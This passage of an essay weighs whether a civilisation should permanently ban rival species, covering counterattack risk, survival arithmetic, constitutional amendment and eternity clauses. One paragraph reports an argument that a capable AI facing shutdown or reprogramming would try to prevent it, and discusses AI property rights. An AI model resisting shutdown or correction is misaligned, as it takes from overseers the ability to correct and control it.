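The chance of a counterattack is 18.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence at each step, and 34 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. A civilisation with a permanent ban would have to take this risk repeatedly. After four attacks at 95 per cent confidence, the chance of at least one counterattack would be 56 per cent.

Survivors make the problem worse, because a few could rebuild a whole species. At a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen's estimate of a little over 700 years is too low, but even 1,400 years is short for a civilisation that planned to be safe for millions of years.

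American officials once faced a similar choice. In 1954 a military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to be a serious threat. The reasoning was that if war had any chance of happening each year, it would happen eventually, and a later war would be worse. The United States did not attack, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. One fortunate outcome doesn't prove that waiting was safe, but the argument for attacking rested on the false assumption that the yearly risk would never fall to zero.

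Korhonen's analysis covers attackers who weigh risks and benefits, but not a civilisation that regards killing other species as a sacred duty. An absolute prohibition on rival species could make a sensible civilisation behave like a fanatical one, because its officials would have to attack even if they judged that the risks outweighed the benefits.

Enforcement can also turn a neutral species into an enemy. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) quotes the objection that firing on ships is a clumsy way to tell other civilisations to stay out of a region, and that it may persuade an expanding civilisation with many star systems to shoot back.

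*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) analyses a similar conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence. Under present law, an AI company can shut down or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system would expect this and try to prevent it. Threatening it with further punishment would achieve little, because it would already face shutdown or reprogramming. A species that the law condemns to destruction would likewise have nothing to lose by fighting.

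A small example with invented payoffs shows how trade could help. Each side receives 3 if both remain peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it receives 5 and its victim nothing. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and receive 1. If peaceful trade adds 4 for each side, mutual peace gives each 7, while attacking a peaceful neighbour still gives only 5. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They think a bare promise not to shut the systems down would help less, because humans could not credibly commit to keeping it.

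Trade makes peace worthwhile in this example but does not guarantee it, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that such rights would not solve every problem. Two species would also need some way to enforce their bargains, and a much stronger one might want nothing the other could sell. But an absolute ban would rule out trade even where it would keep the peace.

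Advanced AI might make a treaty more reliable, as in MacAskill's example of two countries whose military AI obeys the treaty between them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. If two species could make such commitments to each other, the strongest reason for refusing all treaties would disappear. But the same technology could make the ban itself impossible to repeal.

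### Descendants and allies

The law also requires people to know what counts as another species. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, explains why this is difficult. Any two people differ at about 3 million positions in their DNA, and a human and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many. The two lineages separated around 500,000 years ago, yet they could have children together when they met again much later.

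Kornienko uses these figures to argue that gene editing is very unlikely to create a separate human species. That would require a group to have children only among themselves for a long time, which she thinks only a totalitarian government could enforce. Her argument is reassuring for people who share a planet, but distance alone would isolate settlers around other stars. In a civilisation millions of years old, some of them would have been apart for much longer than humans and Neanderthals were.

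The civilisation would then have to decide whether its own descendants were rivals. Attacking them would start a civil war, while sparing them would mean tolerating the kind of rival that the law was meant to prevent. There might also be no clear moment to act, since every generation belongs to the same species as its parents. The population at home would be changing too, and after a million years those who enforce the law might be a different species from those who wrote it. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist doubts that any social condition could be permanent for a species that reproduces biologically, because it would keep evolving, perhaps into one better able to resist.

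A ban on settling other stars, like the one in *Our Likely Future Filter*, would avoid some of these problems. But a civilisation confined to one star system would be easier to destroy, and would know less about what was developing elsewhere.

Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, expects colonies to escape control almost as soon as settlement begins. In his account, the settlers evolve to expand better than the people who stayed behind, and the home planet can survive only by joining them and other civilisations in a network for collective defence. This network would exclude a civilisation that attacked every newcomer, and might attack it. Borisenko's case is very speculative. He considers it highly probable that a friendly civilisation exists within 100 light years, although nobody has found one anywhere. But the ban depends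 on the equally speculative assumption that the civilisation will never need help from another species.

Annas and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their proposal. If a catastrophe made everyone sterile, cloning could save humanity from extinction. They saw no such danger in 2002, but a permanent ban has to remain wise even if circumstances change.

### The cost to the excluded species

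Even if the ban worked perfectly, it might be wrong. Suppose a civilisation of 10 billion people destroys a species of the same size and so reduces its own risk of destruction by one percentage point. It has killed 10 billion to save 100 million on average. Counting future generations on both sides doesn't change the comparison if the two species have similar prospects.

One reply is that it is acceptable for people to favour their own kind. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended giving special weight to human beings without claiming that they matter more from the point of view of the universe. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) applies his argument to malevolent aliens attacking Earth. Williams wrote that in such a case the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

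*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu argues that species membership is morally arbitrary, and that favouring one's own species resembles racism or sexism more than Williams allowed. But the ban is hard to justify even if Williams is right. Taking your own side when someone attacks you is different from attacking a species that has done nothing, just because it might become dangerous. Loyalty would also give members of the other species just as good a reason to fight for theirs.

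The moral harm of a ban depends on how it works. The treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed would prevent people from creating a new species, so it would kill no one. Confining an existing species would take away its freedom and perhaps its future, and exterminating it would be genocide.

### The survival arithmetic

Survival over many centuries depends heavily on small risks. The table uses invented risks for three versions of the ban, and the hazard rate is constant for the first two.

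| Version of the ban | Risk per century | Survives 100 centuries | Survives 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Revisable | 0.3% | 74% | 5% |
| Rigid, with falling risk | 1% at first, halving every century | 98% | 98% |

The first result depends on the risk staying constant. If it does, a danger that is easy to ignore in one century is almost certain to destroy a civilisation over a thousand centuries.

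The second depends on how often people repeal the law by mistake. The 0.3 per cent could consist of a 0.1 per cent risk from enforcing the law when a treaty would have been safer, and a 0.2 per cent risk from repealing it and letting in a species that then destroys the civilisation. If the risk from repeal were 0.9 per cent, the total would be 1 per cent and the revisable law would be no safer than the rigid one.

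In the third version, the risks of all future centuries add up to only about 2 per cent, so the civilisation has a 98 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk halved every 100 centuries instead of every century, that chance would be only 23 per cent.

The risk might fall because the civilisation has already searched its neighbourhood, or because it has reached technological maturity and no rival can have better weapons. It might rise if the civilisation expands, since a longer frontier means more neighbours.

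Over very long periods, whether the risk keeps falling matters more than how high it starts. Suppose the founders think the rigid law's risk is equally likely to stay at 1 per cent per century or to halve every century. Their chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is then 49 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under a revisable law with a constant risk of 0.3 per cent per century. The revisable law gives the better chance of survival for roughly the first 190 centuries. The comparison is biased towards the rigid law, however, because it holds the revisable law's risk constant, and that risk could also fall as people learned how to judge other species.

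The table also leaves out a civilisation with no ban. If rivals had a 2 per cent chance of destroying such a civilisation each century, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries. The rigid ban would then be much better than no ban, and the revisable ban better still.

The civilisation's age is evidence about the size of these risks. If the risk had been a constant 1 per cent a century, the civilisation's chance of lasting a million years would have been less than 1 in 10⁴³, so the law can't have been that dangerous in the past. Luck is a more plausible explanation for its survival if the risk was smaller. At 0.1 per cent a century, about 4 or 5 of every 100,000 such civilisations would last a million years, and each survivor might credit its law.

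### Ways to revise the law

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), which compares designing AI systems to designing institutions, recommends "design for correctability, not for correctness". It argues that the constitutions that endure are those with effective ways to amend them. The data on constitutions support this claim only weakly, but the advice is sensible if founders can't foresee what their successors will face. It is hard to let those successors correct the law without making it easy for them to abandon it by mistake. Any amendment procedure can fail if opponents block a needed change or if a faction captures the procedure.

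**Supermajorities.** An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block it, and the 13 smallest contain less than 5 per cent of the population. A party can also win a supermajority of seats without a supermajority of votes. In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party and its allies won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with 53 per cent of the vote, and the following year they replaced the constitution without any votes from the opposition.

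**Delays.** Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so a brief panic is not enough to change the constitution. But the second vote needs only a simple majority, so a faction that stays popular through one election can still pass its amendment. A delay may also prevent a timely response to a crisis. Between distant stars, ten years of debate would make little difference, since fleets would take centuries to arrive. If the rival were an AI system on the same planet, ten years might be far too long.

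If a ban on rival species had an expiry date, it could lapse during a political quarrel. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. Opponents did not have to repeal the ban, because it ended in 2004 when Congress failed to renew it. Renewal could also become automatic. Egypt's rulers repeatedly extended a state of emergency that began in 1981, and it lasted until 2012.

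A ban with a fixed review date is safer than one with a fixed expiry date, because it continues if nobody acts. Annas and colleagues cite a 2002 report from the US National Research Council that recommended a legal ban on human cloning, with a scientific review within five years. Under that proposal, legislators would reconsider the ban only if the review found that cloning was likely to be safe and effective, and a broad national debate suggested that reconsidering it was justified. A similar law on rival species could stay in force until independent investigators had found a way to verify a species' promises. However, whoever appoints the investigators can decide the result.

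A law can be revised through reinterpretation, without any change to its text. Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and says that the country will never maintain armed forces. Governments have interpreted it to allow forces for self-defence, and in 2014 the cabinet decided that these could also defend an ally in some circumstances. *Living constitutions* (2026), on written principles for national AI models, favours such flexibility and warns that an overly rigid constitution comes to misrepresent its society and loses legitimacy. But interpreters can also remove a protection that people want to keep. In 2016 Bolivian voters refused to relax the limit on presidential terms, and a year later the constitutional court let President Evo Morales run again anyway. The effect of a ban on rival species could likewise depend largely on who decides what "rival" means.

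**Local experiments.** Oregon's voters decriminalised the possession of small amounts of hard drugs in 2020, and the state's legislature reversed most of the policy in 2024. Other states could learn from the result without taking the same risk. A central government can block such experiments, and people who profit from one may defend it after it has failed. Local experiments are also poorly suited to a ban on rival species, because a colony that admits a dangerous species may endanger every other colony. The civilisation could safely test only reversible steps, such as exchanging messages.

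**Protected dissent.** After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. Such a unit keeps other views under consideration during a long calm, but commanders can ignore it or appoint people who raise only harmless objections. Israel still suffered another surprise attack in October 2023. In the civilisation with the ban, dissenters would at least need the right to argue for a treaty without being treated as traitors.

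Switzerland comes close to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's idea of an institution that is stable against everything except endorsed change. Its constitution can change only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree. Swiss men used this procedure to refuse women the vote in national elections in 1959, and granted it only in 1971. Women had the strongest reason to want the change but could not vote on it. A species under the ban would also have no vote, so the civilisation could follow its endorsed procedure perfectly and never hear the best argument against the law.

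A civilisation could also combine these methods. It might require an ordinary majority to open talks with another species, a supermajority in two votes a generation apart to sign a treaty, and an even larger supermajority to give up its means of defence. The most reversible steps would then be the easiest, and people could learn from each before deciding on the next. These rules would be too slow if the rival was already stronger and demanded an immediate answer. For that case, the law would need a separate emergency power to negotiate or surrender, which officials might abuse by inventing an emergency.

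### Eternity clauses

Some constitutions contain eternity clauses, which forbid any amendment of certain principles. Germany's is the best known. In 1933, with communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the building, two-thirds of parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The constitution of 1949 therefore forbids amendments that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy, however large the majority. It still lets the people freely adopt an entirely new constitution.

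An eternity clause can make a legal takeover harder and protect minorities from a temporary majority, but it depends on judges and officials who are willing to enforce it. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term and forbade any amendment of that limit. In 2015 the Supreme Court set the limit aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. In 1989 Portugal amended its list of unamendable principles, which had protected the nationalisation of major industries.

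The strongest objection is that founders may make an injustice permanent. In March 1861, trying to prevent a civil war, the US Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it, and the war made it irrelevant. If it had taken effect and worked as intended, later generations could have ended slavery nationally only by breaking the constitution. The ban on rival species could commit a civilisation to something just as bad, and the victims would never have a vote.

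An eternity clause that protects free debate and fair elections preserves the means of correcting other mistakes, whereas one that requires the destruction of other species closes off a decision that people may later understand much better. A civilisation has a better case for permanently banning anyone from admitting a rival species in secret or alone than for permanently banning admission altogether.

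### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a way to avoid permanent decisions until people are better prepared to make them. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and other irreversible disasters to a very low level. It would then enter a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, to debate what kind of future would be best before committing to one. Ord thinks humanity would lose little by waiting. He estimates that the expansion of the universe shrinks the region humanity could reach by about one part in five billion each year, so 10,000 years of debate would lose about 1 part in 500,000.

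A civilisation following this plan would keep the ban on rival species for now and leave open whether to make it permanent. It could also move towards permanence in stages, starting with a revisable ban and making it harder to change only after the reasons for it had survived long criticism.

One objection is that someone would have to prevent irreversible changes while the debate continued, since a single group that settled other stars or created a powerful new species could decide the question for everyone. The long reflection might therefore need a temporary version of the ban, enforced by something like a world government. Hanson's worries about entrenchment would apply to that government, because its rulers could always say that the reflection wasn't finished.

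Long debate also might not lead people towards the truth. They might agree because they found better arguments, because they tired of disagreeing, or because one faction controlled the schools and the AI advisers. MacAskill concedes that a full long reflection seems unlikely, and offers it as an ideal that societies could approach by remaining diverse and open to moral argument.

The outcome of the debate may depend on who takes part. If only members of the founding species deliberate, they may conclude after a thousand years that their own safety justifies almost anything. Admitting other species to the debate would already relax the ban. As a compromise, they could exchange arguments with a distant species while keeping its ships away, although this would reveal their location and might teach the other species something dangerous. Korhonen considers contact relatively low-risk because a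 suspicious civilisation would have to consider that a friendly message might be bait, sent to expose hostile civilisations so that the sender could attack them first.
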